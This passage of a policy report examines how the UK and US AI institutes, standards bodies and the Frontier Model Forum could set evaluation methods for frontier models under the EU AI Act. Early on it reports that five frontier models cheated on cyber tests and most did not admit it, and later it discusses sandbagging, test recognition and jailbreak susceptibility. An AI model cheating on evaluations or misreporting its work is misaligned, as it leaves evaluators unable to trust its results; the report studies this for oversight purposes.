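This complicates a legal duty to bring out a model's full abilities. If performance keeps rising with spending, no affordable test can find the maximum, and the tester has to decide how much spending is enough. The Code requires testers to at least match the elicitation skill of likely misusers, but this does not settle the budget, because spending more on tokens takes no skill. The budget should instead reflect how much an attacker could spend, which would be very different for a criminal gang and a hostile state. The institute returned to the problem in a July 2026 briefing, which MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) summarises. The institute advised readers always to interpret a model's cyber risk in light of the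 computing budget behind the estimate, and warned that the most informative tests may be expensive.

Scores can also be too high. In another study that month, the institute tested five frontier models for cheating on cyber tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked. A provider could therefore underestimate a model by giving it too few tokens and overestimate it by failing to read the transcripts, possibly in the same test, and the two errors would not necessarily cancel out.

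The AI Office can use these findings to ask a provider good questions, such as what token budget it used and how it looked for cheating, but not to decide where to set the minimum.

### The US center

The American counterpart is part of NIST, the US government's measurement and standards agency, and began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and it later evaluated Claude 3.5 Sonnet jointly with the UK institute, according to the EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*.

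The Trump administration changed the institute's purpose in June 2025. NIST (2025) announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and serve as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that the government officially renamed AI "Super Intelligence" in September 2026. The center then took its current name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

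According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, the center is still assigned much of the work of a safety institute. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for risks to national security, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It is also supposed to assess models from adversary countries, "ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The AI Act regulates American technologies, and many in Washington consider it burdensome. A center with these instructions could hardly act as a neutral judge of what the Act requires, though it can produce excellent measurements.

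The center's leadership has been unstable too. Chris Fall became director in April 2026 and resigned three months later, leaving NIST's director in charge, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026). A draft bill that the House Science Committee (2026) published in June would write the director's duties into law, including evaluating defences against jailbreaks and model tampering. That would make the mandate harder to change quickly.

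#### Its evaluations of Chinese models

The center's best-known publications are evaluations of Chinese models. The first, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that the American models did better on nearly all of them, and that the DeepSeek models cost more and were much easier to hijack or jailbreak. The center also found that the DeepSeek models repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American ones.

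The software developer Eric Hartford argued in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (2025) that the report was political, since it offered no evidence of backdoors or spyware. The choice of what to test gives his suspicion some support. The center measured agreement with a foreign political party's narratives, which matters to the US government, and did so again when it tested another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking.

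A later evaluation is more reassuring about the method. When the center tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026, it used nine benchmarks in five domains. Two of the benchmarks were held out, so developers could not have trained their models on the questions. One of these was PortBench, a software engineering test that the center built itself. NIST concluded that the model was about eight months behind the leading American ones. It also reported that DeepSeek V4 was more cost-efficient than the most cost-competitive American model on five of seven benchmarks, a finding that a purely political exercise would probably have left out. Its costs ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher.

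The held-out tests were useful again in evaluating GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The company claimed that the model's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. The center agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model (one that anyone can download) for coding, but found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on the center's own private benchmark. On the scale used in the center's chart of overall capability, a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, raising a 50% chance of success to about 91%.

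A provider under the AI Act could make the same kind of claim about its own model on public benchmarks, and a regulator with a private test could check it. But outsiders cannot check the regulator. If the center published PortBench, developers could train on it, but as long as it stays private, Z.ai has to trust the result. A second institute in another country could address this by running the private test independently.

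### Joint tests

The institutes already have an organisation in which they could do that. Governments founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. A year later, its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK coordinates its work, as the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union (represented by the AI Office), France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US.

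The network ran three joint testing exercises in its first year.

| Results published | What the institutes tested | Who led |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | One model on mathematics, reading comprehension and multilingual knowledge | US, UK and Singapore |
| February 2025 | Whether models follow safety rules in different languages | Singapore, Japan and UK |
| July 2025 | Agents, for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber attacks | UK, Singapore and Japan |

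For the first exercise, three institutes ran Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on the same three public benchmarks. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, the teams met weekly and recorded settings such as the randomness and maximum length of the model's answers. They used both Inspect and Moonshot, a testing tool from Singapore, to see how well the two worked together. In its summary, the US government stressed that small differences in method can affect results.

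The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) presents the second exercise, which tested two open-weight models in ten languages with more than 6,000 translated prompts. Both people and AI models graded the answers. The strength of safeguards varied by language, and the AI graders sometimes disagreed with the human ones. The Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) names institutes from every network member except the United States among the participants.

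The third exercise is the closest to the dangerous capabilities that worry European regulators. The AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). It has therefore practised alongside more experienced institutes. The participants mainly wanted to understand problems of method, and treated the models' scores as secondary.

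That was a reasonable priority, but a regulator would also want to know how much two competent teams' results can differ. Part of any gap is due to chance. The mathematics benchmark in the first exercise, GSM8K, has 1,319 questions. If a model answers about 95% of them correctly, two independent runs will usually differ by less than 2 percentage points, so a larger gap suggests a difference in method. Agent benchmarks are often much smaller. With 40 tasks and a 50% chance of success on each, two runs could differ by 20 points through chance alone. A provider and the AI Office could therefore test the same agent with the same method and reach opposite conclusions about whether it crosses a risk threshold. They would need many repeated runs to distinguish chance from a real disagreement, which makes thorough testing even more expensive.

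### The first common guidance

In February 2026, the network's members drew on their experience to set out eight points of agreement in the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. For example, evaluations should have clear objectives, and others should in principle be able to repeat them. The members also listed five questions on which they had not agreed, including what evaluators should keep secret and what they should do first when money is short.

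Five months later the network issued its first guidance document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It is most specific on elicitation, where it builds on a protocol from the UK institute. Evaluators should divide a benchmark into three separate sets:

1. An exploratory set of perhaps two to five items, on which they try things out by hand.
2. A tuning set, usually 70–80% of the items, on which they improve prompts and settings.
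3. An evaluation set, usually 20–30%, which they do not look at until the tuning is finished and which alone provides the reported score.

Without this separation, a tester may find prompts that happen to suit the test questions and report a score that the model could not repeat on new ones. The network considers this one of the most common and serious mistakes in elicitation. The separation does make the final score less precise, because a benchmark of 100 items leaves only 20 to 30 for it. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and accepts that a very large benchmark would need a smaller share for tuning.

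Other advice covers problems the institutes have met in practice. Evaluators should check whether a benchmark has become too easy to separate strong models, record whether safeguards were on, and keep full logs. They should look for cheating and report any sign that a model recognised it was being tested. If an AI model grades the answers, people should check a representative sample of the grades.

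A European regulator could use much of this immediately. The network refers to the Code of Practice, whose Appendix 3 requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible. If a provider tuned its prompts on the questions it used for its final score, the AI Office could point out that ten members of the network, including the United States and the EU, had advised against it.

However, the guidance covers only a small part of what the Code requires. It is for outside evaluators who run existing, automatically graded tests, and it leaves out tests of safeguards, agents, a model's tendencies, and how much a model helps people with dangerous tasks. Most of the hard cases under Article 55 fall into those categories. For agents, the network refers readers to work by METR, NIST and others. NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) has since begun to fill another gap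 by covering studies of how much AI helps people.

The network also took 20 months from its founding to produce this document. At METR's latest growth rate, time horizons lengthen almost 50-fold in that period. The delay did little harm to advice about splitting data and keeping logs, but it would do much more harm to a list of benchmarks. In the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members promised further guidance, especially on agents, where methods change fastest.

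### Access depends on consent

The UK institute has no legal power to demand a model. Leading developers voluntarily let it test their models before release, but Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving the institute access first, although similar American organisations had access. This was the first time the institute had missed the pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

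On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. An official said the US wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners, and justified the policy "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had said it was working with the US government to expand access to partners abroad as quickly as possible.

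The administration then changed its mind. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again share models with the institute before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days of interruption from the news of the White House's request. By then, Mythos 5.1 had been out for 40 days.

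An interruption of a few weeks does not make the institute's methods worse, and the institute can still develop and compare many of them on public models. But some problems, such as better ways of cheating or of recognising a test, appear only in the newest models, and an institute without access learns about them late. A rule that tied the European state of the art to the institute's current practice would also depend indirectly on decisions in Washington.

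Dependence on developers could also make an institute reluctant to criticise them. The UK institute has public funding and its own management, but it cannot test models before release without the companies' cooperation. It did publish the finding that all five frontier models in its study had cheated, which gives some reassurance, but it is less clear whether the institute would declare a major developer's entire approach to evaluation out of date.

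The AI Security Institute does not claim that role. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published the day after the Telegraph's report, it stated that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It wants to work with them on best practice that could later inform formal standards. This is sensible for a body that relies on goodwill, but it leaves someone else to decide when a provider has fallen short.

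### No standing under EU law

Only the Commission can make that decision. A British or American institute cannot order a provider to change its tests for the European market, and ignoring its advice does not in itself break EU law. France's institute, INESIA, is inside the EU but has no enforcement power over these models either. Its 2026 advice for the network was that evaluators with limited resources should start with light tests and be clear about which decision the results will inform, but providers do not have to follow it.

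The institutes' work can still gain legal weight through the AI Office. The Office could repeat the network's advice on elicitation in its own guidelines, or cite a British study when it asks a provider about token budgets. It would not have to invent the method, though it would be responsible for justifying it if a provider went to court. The Office is also a member of the network, so it can argue for guidance on subjects that are urgent under Article 55.

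Closer cooperation on individual models would be more difficult. The Office can demand access to a model, and the UK institute has far more people who know how to test one. But if the Commission appointed the institute's staff as its independent experts, a provider might well object that employees of a foreign government are not independent. The provider might also refuse to let its confidential information leave the EU's control, especially after two allied governments could not agree on who should test a model first.

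## The standards bodies CEN-CENELEC, ISO/IEC and NIST

An evaluation method would carry the most legal weight under the AI Act if it became part of a harmonised standard. CEN and CENELEC write these standards, which national AI institutes cannot do. The two are private organisations whose members are Europe's national standards bodies, such as AFNOR in France. They often adopt documents from two international bodies, ISO and IEC. The American agency NIST supplies guidance and draft text that ISO and IEC can use.

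The Commission's published requests for AI standards cover only "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those used in sensitive areas such as recruitment, medical devices and policing. They do not cover the evaluation of general-purpose models.

### From request to citation

EN 18286, a quality management standard for AI providers, was the first of the requested standards to reach public consultation, and its history shows how the procedure works.

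The Commission has to start the process with a request that lists the documents it wants, the legal provisions they should support and the deadlines. CEN and CENELEC's *From policy to practice* (2026), which addresses newly appointed committee officers, explains that a standard cannot appear in the EU's Official Journal without a request. The Commission requested AI standards on 22 May 2023, according to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions. This was more than a year before the AI Act became law, and in 2025 the Commission replaced the request with one that matched the final text.

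A technical committee then writes the draft. CEN and CENELEC set up theirs, Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), in June 2021. Experts join through their national standards bodies and work in groups on subjects such as risk management and cybersecurity. Seven Commission officials, five of them from the AI Office, follow the work as observers. They explain what the law requires but do not vote or draft.

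The public enquiry comes next, and anyone in a member country can comment through the national body. The enquiry on EN 18286 closed on 22 January 2026. The drafters then work through the comments, and the national bodies vote. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026).

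An adopted standard has no legal effect under the AI Act until the Commission has assessed it and cited it in the Official Journal. The Commission described this assessment in a February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman. Outside consultants usually check draft standards, but for the AI Act the Commission's own staff do it, using the consultants' checklist. The requirements must leave no room for arbitrary choices, the tests must be reproducible, and an annex must match each clause to the legal provision it supports. A dozen officials reviewed all the AI drafts in February 2025 and found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together. At the time of the reply, the Official Journal did not yet cite any standard for the Act.

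### The presumption of conformity and its fallback

The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards explains that a provider following a cited standard is presumed to comply with the law, so the authorities bear the burden of proving otherwise.

Article 55(2) extends this presumption of conformity to the duty to evaluate models with systemic risk, as far as the standard covers that duty. If a harmonised standard required evaluators to count a model's refusals as successes, a provider that did so would no longer have to persuade the AI Office that its method was good enough. Instead, the Office would have to show that it wasn't. The Code of Practice gives providers no such protection. They can rely on it only until a harmonised standard is published, so lawmakers evidently meant the standard to be the permanent solution.

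The same protection could become a problem if the standard named a particular benchmark, because a provider could keep using the benchmark after models outgrew it and still benefit from the presumption until someone changed the standard or its citation. A member state or the European Parliament can formally object to a cited standard, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference. Neither the Scientific Panel nor an outside researcher can start that procedure.

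Article 41 lets the Commission adopt "common specifications", technical requirements set by legal act, if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss its deadline or deliver something unsatisfactory. Complying with these specifications also creates a presumption of conformity. A provider that departs from them has to justify that its own solution is at least equivalent, so in practice they would be more binding than a standard.

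Common specifications for frontier evaluation would not require the Commission to wait for a committee to agree. But under the article's 2024 wording, the Commission must first have requested a standard, and it has not requested one for general-purpose models. Even for high-risk systems, where the standards are late, it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans for common specifications and might issue guidance instead. Kommerskollegium's *Common Specifications*, a brief from Sweden's trade agency, says that the copyright in such documents is unresolved and warns that expanding their use before the EU reforms its standards system could cause fragmentation.

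### Where the work stands in late 2026

The Act allows the Commission to request standards that cover, "as applicable", the duties of general-purpose model providers (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*). Bertuzzi (2025) reported in November that the Commission had chosen to wait until it had tested the Code in practice, which could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030.

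JTC 21 does not appear to have started such work on its own initiative either. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (ETUC, 2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation publishes with committee members, lists the projects under way in December 2025. They range from logging and computer vision to the environmental impact of AI, and none deals with dangerous capabilities or systemic risk.

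The committee was already behind on its existing work. The 2023 request had set a deadline of 30 April 2025. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted what they called exceptional measures to make the main standards available by the last quarter of 2026, about a year and a half late. A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts. At a meeting in Copenhagen a month later, Commission representatives blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. The risk management group was working through more than 400 requests to reconsider its decisions, and the cybersecurity group was rewriting its draft after a critical review by the Commission.

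These delays helped change the law. In a recital to the Digital Omnibus, the European Union cites the "delayed preparation of standards" for high-risk systems. All the Act's rules were originally due to apply by August 2027, but European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year of full effect.

EN 18286 took almost 38 months from request to adoption. In that time, METR's time horizons would grow about 1,500-fold at the latest rate, or more than 40-fold at the older one. The draft on accuracy and robustness, which is closer to evaluation, moved more slowly. JTC 21 expected to send it to public enquiry in February 2026, almost 33 months after the request, and the comments and vote would come after that.

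Some of this delay was specific to the first AI standards, whose drafters began before the law was final. But the usual pace is even slower. Orgalim, an association of European technology manufacturers, cites an official evaluation that found an average of 6.1 years from the drafting of a request to citation in the Official Journal. If the Commission requested a standard on frontier evaluation in January 2027 and JTC 21 took as long as it did on EN 18286, the standards bodies would adopt the standard in March 2030. At the average pace, the Official Journal would cite it in early 2033.

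#### The proposed reform

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the 2012 law that governs European standards. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) notes that the current system has adapted poorly to fast-moving technologies, particularly software. The proposal would cut the average time to set a standard from six years to four (*EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, The Brussels Times, 2026), which is still too long for a list of benchmarks.

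Two other changes might matter more for frontier AI. Companies could use interim results of the standards process to support their claims of conformity, and other organisations that develop standards could contribute where a need is urgent or highly specialised. This could bring people who test advanced models into the formal system. Orgalim had argued against creating more European standards organisations because there are already too few experts to staff the existing ones. That objection is serious in frontier evaluation, where a few hundred people at most have the relevant experience. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the law.

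### What existing documents ask of an evaluator

Under an agreement between CEN and ISO, European committees can adopt international standards in full. The joint ISO/IEC committee on AI has several projects on testing, two of which appear in the ETUC newsletter.

ISO/IEC 23282 defines methods for measuring the output quality of systems that process language, and helps evaluators select, apply and interpret these methods. It assesses "functional suitability", or how well a system does its intended job, such as whether a translation system translates accurately. Under Article 55, evaluators often have to test for abilities that nobody wanted the model to have, such as helping to design a pathogen. A low score on such a test is reassuring only if the elicitation was sound.

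The other project, ISO/IEC 24029-3, deals with statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks, the kind of program behind modern AI models. It covers how to select, apply and manage such methods. This is useful for a system that meets ordinary variation, such as blurred images or misspelt words, but an attacker does not choose inputs at random. Suppose a safeguard fails on 1 in 10,000 randomly varied prompts. An evaluator could truthfully report 99.99% reliability. Someone who sends 10,000 such prompts independently would still get through at least once with a probability of

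1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 63%

A skilled attacker who learns from each failure would need far fewer attempts. An average over random inputs therefore cannot replace the Code's tests against deliberate attacks.

International standards do not always fit European law, even when they cover the same subject. ISO/IEC 42001 sets out a management system for organisations that develop or use AI. The Commission rejected it as a basis for the Act's quality management duty because its concept of risk and overall objective differed from the Act's, so JTC 21 had to write EN 18286. An international standard on frontier evaluation could be rejected for the same reason if it focused on risks to the company using it, because Article 55 is about risks to the public.

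NIST's guidance is closer to the work of a frontier evaluator. Its January 2026 draft, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, divides an evaluation into three stages. Evaluators first define what they want to find out and choose benchmarks that measure it. They then design the test procedure, run it and record the results. Finally, they analyse the data, report the uncertainty and limit their claims to what the test supports. The practices are voluntary. Because the draft is about automated benchmarks, it offers little help with studies in which people use a model to attempt a dangerous task.

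A companion report from February, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, goes further into the mathematics and separates a model's accuracy on a benchmark's particular questions from its accuracy on the wider class they represent. If a model always answers the same 80 of 100 questions correctly, repeating the test shows no variation, so its accuracy on the benchmark is exactly 80%. But if the 100 questions are a random sample from a larger class, the standard error for that class is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points, and a 95% interval runs from about 72% to 88%. A provider that reported only the benchmark accuracy would appear far more certain than its evidence allowed. A regulator could reasonably insist on the estimate for the larger class, since attackers will not limit themselves to the benchmark's questions.

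NIST can publish such guidance quickly because it does not need the votes of national delegations. It has also begun writing early drafts of AI standards, including one on testing, to submit to international committees. Its text could eventually become a harmonised European standard through ISO and CEN. Some Europeans would find that hard to accept, given the US center's instructions to secure American dominance of international standards. The statistical guidance would probably be the least contentious, because rules for calculating a standard error are less open to political influence than a choice about which risks to test for.

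### Who writes the standards

Around 200 people from 22 European countries registered for JTC 21's Copenhagen meeting. Trade unions, consumers, small businesses, and equality and children's rights groups had representatives there. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, took part through national delegations.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the committee. The Commission replied that civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts in a survey of JTC 21's participants. Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right, because the committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them, and a code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's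 affiliations. "Independents" could also include consultants with corporate clients, and the complaint asked for those clients to be made public.

The complaint also called for the committee to follow the conflict-of-interest rules that apply to the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission objected that these rules would exclude AI providers and deprive the committee of essential expertise. The objection has merit because experts are already scarce. But without the rules, a provider's employee can help write the standard that the provider will later rely on, whereas the Scientific Panel excludes such employees.

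Taking part is also expensive. An expert may need to attend meetings and read drafts for several years, usually at their employer's expense, which a large company can afford more easily than a charity or a university department. The EU gives the four organisations that represent small firms, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions a total of about €4.2 million a year for their work across every field of standardisation. It has also given more than €7 million to over 900 experts on digital standards through a fellowship scheme, an average of less than €8,000 each. The four organisations still name the cost and length of the process among their main difficulties. On 3 December 2026 SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), written with two other business groups, called for the new law to give small firms stronger representation.

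Still, money is not the only source of influence in JTC 21. Small Business Standards (SBS) leads the working group that wrote EN 18286, and the trade unions lead the group on inclusiveness. The committee is also more open than a meeting of the leading AI developers would be, since anyone can comment on its drafts during the public enquiry.

### Standards as part of EU law

The Court of Justice has made it harder to treat standards as private documents. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a builder sued the supplier of crushed stone that had swelled beneath the floors of an Irish youth centre and damaged the building. The case depended partly on whether the stone met a harmonised standard. The Court held that it could interpret the standard because the standard formed part of EU law once cited in the Official Journal. The Court also stressed the Commission's duty to monitor the drafting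 in detail and check the final text.

A dispute over AI evaluation could follow the same path. If a harmonised standard required "adequate elicitation", the Court might have to decide what that meant, and its answer would bind every provider in the EU that relied on the standard.

In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for copies of four standards on toy safety. The Commission refused, citing the standards bodies' copyright. The Court ruled that the public had an overriding interest in seeing standards that form part of EU law, so the Commission had to disclose them. The October 2026 proposal would make such standards available for free.

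Free access to harmonised standards makes the law fairer, but it creates an unusual problem for AI evaluation because any test questions in a standard would be public, unlike PortBench, which has stayed private. A standard could describe how to build and run a private test, but it would have to leave out the questions.

The ruling did not settle whether the public may see how a standard is developed. The European Ombudsman pointed out in a letter of April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court had taken no position on agendas, minutes and participant lists. The Commission argues that drafts, minutes and lists of participants are not part of EU law and that releasing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. In her final decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency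 and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman found no maladministration and considered the Commission's review of standards meaningful. However, she made non-binding suggestions that the Commission press the standards bodies for more transparency.

The reasons for choosing a method that is supposed to be the state of the art matter almost as much as the choice. A researcher reading a finished standard can see which elicitation technique it recommends, but not whether the committee rejected another because it didn't work or because a large company found it too expensive.

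### Consensus and the forefront

The most fundamental objection is that committees work by consensus, which in standardisation means general agreement without sustained opposition from any important interest. A method therefore has to be familiar to most participants and acceptable to those who will have to use it. By the time it meets those conditions, it is likely to be what the Code calls best practice, and the Code places the state of the art beyond best practice. A faster procedure would not solve this, because a new method usually begins with a few researchers who disagree with everyone else.

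The European Commission's request for high-risk standards supports this view. It refers to the "generally acknowledged state of the art", a phrase from Article 8 of the Act. A method that one laboratory published last month might be the best in the world without being generally acknowledged. Article 55 omits "generally acknowledged", which suggests a more demanding level for the most advanced models, though the lawmakers may not have intended such a fine distinction.

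JTC 21's consensus would differ from best practice as the Code defines it, which depends only on acceptance among the providers. A committee that includes consumer groups, academics and public authorities could ask for more than the providers want. It could also ask for less, because most of its members have never tested a frontier model and might not know what is possible. Either way, the presumption of conformity would apply to whatever the committee agreed and the Commission cited, so a provider could satisfy Article 55 with methods that fall short of the Code's definition of the state of the art.

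Defenders of standards can answer that a standard could regulate how providers select methods and what evidence they must produce, both of which change slowly, without choosing the methods itself. It could adopt the rules on tuning, record-keeping and cheating that the international network of AI institutes has already agreed on. It could require a graph of performance against computing budget, with an explanation of why the chosen budget matches what a likely attacker could use. It could also require providers to replace a benchmark once it becomes too easy for the leading models. Such rules would have been good advice in 2024 and probably still will be in 2030.

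This is also the kind of standard that JTC 21 has finished. EN 18286 covers how organisations should manage quality and leaves the technical tests to other documents, many of which were still in development.

A process standard might not easily meet the criteria in the Commission's checklist. An instruction to "choose a suitable benchmark" leaves much room for arbitrary choices. Under the checklist, requirements should concern the product rather than the company's competence or resources, yet an evaluation's result depends heavily on the testers' skill and budget. The Commission would have to apply these criteria flexibly, as it presumably must for any standard on how a company manages quality.

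The standard could instead refer to a separate list of approved methods that experts update every few months. This would keep the standard current, but the Commission would be granting a presumption of conformity to methods it had not assessed when it cited the standard. Limiting the presumption to the process and the quality of the evidence would be safer, and Article 55(2) permits this because the presumption extends only as far as the standard does. The AI Office could still challenge a provider that had followed every step correctly but used a benchmark that was too easy.

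## The Frontier Model Forum and the AI developers

AI developers have practical experience that most members of a standards committee lack. They test their models both during training and before release, and they can publish joint guidance without waiting for national delegations to vote. Their association, the Frontier Model Forum, has a mandate to identify best practices for the safety of the most advanced models. It also has the most obvious stake in the outcome, since its members would have to pass the tests it endorsed.

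### Six American companies

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023. In their joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, they promised to advance technical evaluations and benchmarks. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, gave the US Congress the same list of six members.

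All six Forum members are American. Companies outside the Forum include xAI, whose Grok 3 is above the AI Act's training-compute threshold, the French company Mistral, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter estimate that up to 15 companies have systemic-risk duties. If 15 do, the Forum's members make up at most 40% of them. An agreement within the Forum is therefore good but not conclusive evidence of what providers accept as best practice.

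The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page requires a member to show that it can develop or widely deploy frontier models, that it reviews their safety, and that it supports outside research and evaluation. Members must also commit money for at least three years. Universities and testing organisations cannot meet the first condition, so they can advise the Forum but not join it.

The Forum is a non-profit of the kind that US tax law reserves for business associations. Its members fund it through fees and their representatives sit on its board, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists one board member per company, and at least four of the six have job titles in policy or public affairs. The Forum's operating revenue in the 2025 financial year was $3 million, less than a twentieth of what the UK AI Security Institute has, so it depends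 on its members' staff for most technical work.

The Forum also manages the AI Safety Fund, which AI companies and philanthropists created to pay for outside research. The fund has awarded more than $9 million in two rounds. One grant went to the Virology Capabilities Test. SecureBio wrote the test's 322 questions about practical problems in virus research, and experts checked them.

### The Forum's advice on testing

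The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) is its most direct guidance on evaluation. It describes three types of assessment, which a developer would typically use in this order as its models become more capable:

1. A relative capability assessment compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model already judged safe. It takes a few days.
2. A bottleneck assessment tests for a specific ability that experts believe stands between an attacker and serious harm. If novices usually fail to make a biological weapon because they lack laboratory skills, the developer tests whether the model can make up for that lack. This takes from a few days to a couple of weeks.
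3. A threat simulation assessment acts out a large part of an attack using safe substitutes. Novices might attempt a series of laboratory steps, some with the model and some without, so that the developer can measure how much it helps.

The advice includes checking whether a low score reflects a refusal or deliberate underperformance, and testing a version of the model that refuses less, because attackers may be able to remove refusals. Developers should also match their elicitation to what a realistic attacker could achieve and leave a margin for techniques that outsiders discover after release. The Code of Practice, published three months later, takes a similar approach to elicitation.

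But the Forum leaves the hardest choices to each company. It sets no minimum computing budget, sample size or passing score, and it accepts that any method that rigorously connects evidence to conclusions "may be equally valid".

The Forum is also more lenient than the Code when a developer compares a new model with an older, safe one. Under the Code, the two count as similar only if any rise in benchmark scores is negligible, but the Forum accepts that a modest increase may not call for deeper testing if the model seems far from a dangerous level. Suppose a company treats 3 points as modest and compares each model with its predecessor. After five releases, scores could have risen by 15 points without a thorough assessment. The Forum says developers may prevent this by deciding in advance how large an increase triggers fuller testing, but it doesn't suggest a figure.

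The companies' published model reports mostly fit this guidance because it describes what the companies already do. Several of its examples come from OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports. OpenAI's later decision to count GPT-6 Astra's refusals as successes also fits the advice to separate refusal from inability. But the wording is so flexible that a company would struggle to violate it.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) is no stricter. It presents members' current and emerging practices "rather than prescribed standards" and says that outside tests complement internal ones but do not replace them. Under its approach, developers decide when to involve outsiders and how deeply, whereas the Code requires external evaluators unless a provider qualifies for an exception. The Forum acknowledges that its members often disagree about the purpose of outside tests but does not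 say which company holds which view. A regulator therefore cannot tell whether a weak recommendation reflects scientific doubt or one member's veto.

### How far company practices agree

In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (July 2025), Stelling, Yang and colleagues compared the third draft of the Code with public documents from more than a dozen companies. They found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the draft's safety and security measures. This makes it hard to argue that the drafters invented unrealistic duties.

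It is weaker evidence of a consensus. Five companies are fewer than half of those in the study, and a policy document may describe a plan that the company has not carried out. The researchers did not present their findings as a measure of legal compliance.

Later research found that many of the companies' commitments were vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the safety policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria. Scores were low, and the researchers often could not predict from a policy what the company would do or check afterwards whether it had done so. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the policies also differ in how often companies test their models and how much margin they leave before a danger threshold.

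In the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), members broadly agree that they should watch for models that help unskilled people carry out sophisticated cyber attacks and models that carry out whole attacks alone. They agree much less on how to define these capabilities and test for them. The table shows a simplified version of a main threshold for each company, and the public benchmarks that the Forum found in that company's model reports.

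| Company | A main threshold for cyber risk | Public benchmarks cited |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Helps a moderately skilled person find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation | CTIBench, Cybench, CyberMetric, SECURE |
| Anthropic | Significantly enhances or automates sophisticated, destructive attacks | Cybench, CyberGym, SWE-bench Verified |
| Google DeepMind | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | SWE-bench Verified |
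| Meta | Takes over a well-protected corporate network automatically | Cybench, CyberSecEval 4 |
| Microsoft | Helps a person of low to medium skill carry out highly disruptive attacks | SecBench |
| OpenAI | Removes bottlenecks to attacks on a large scale, for example by automating them | CVE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified |

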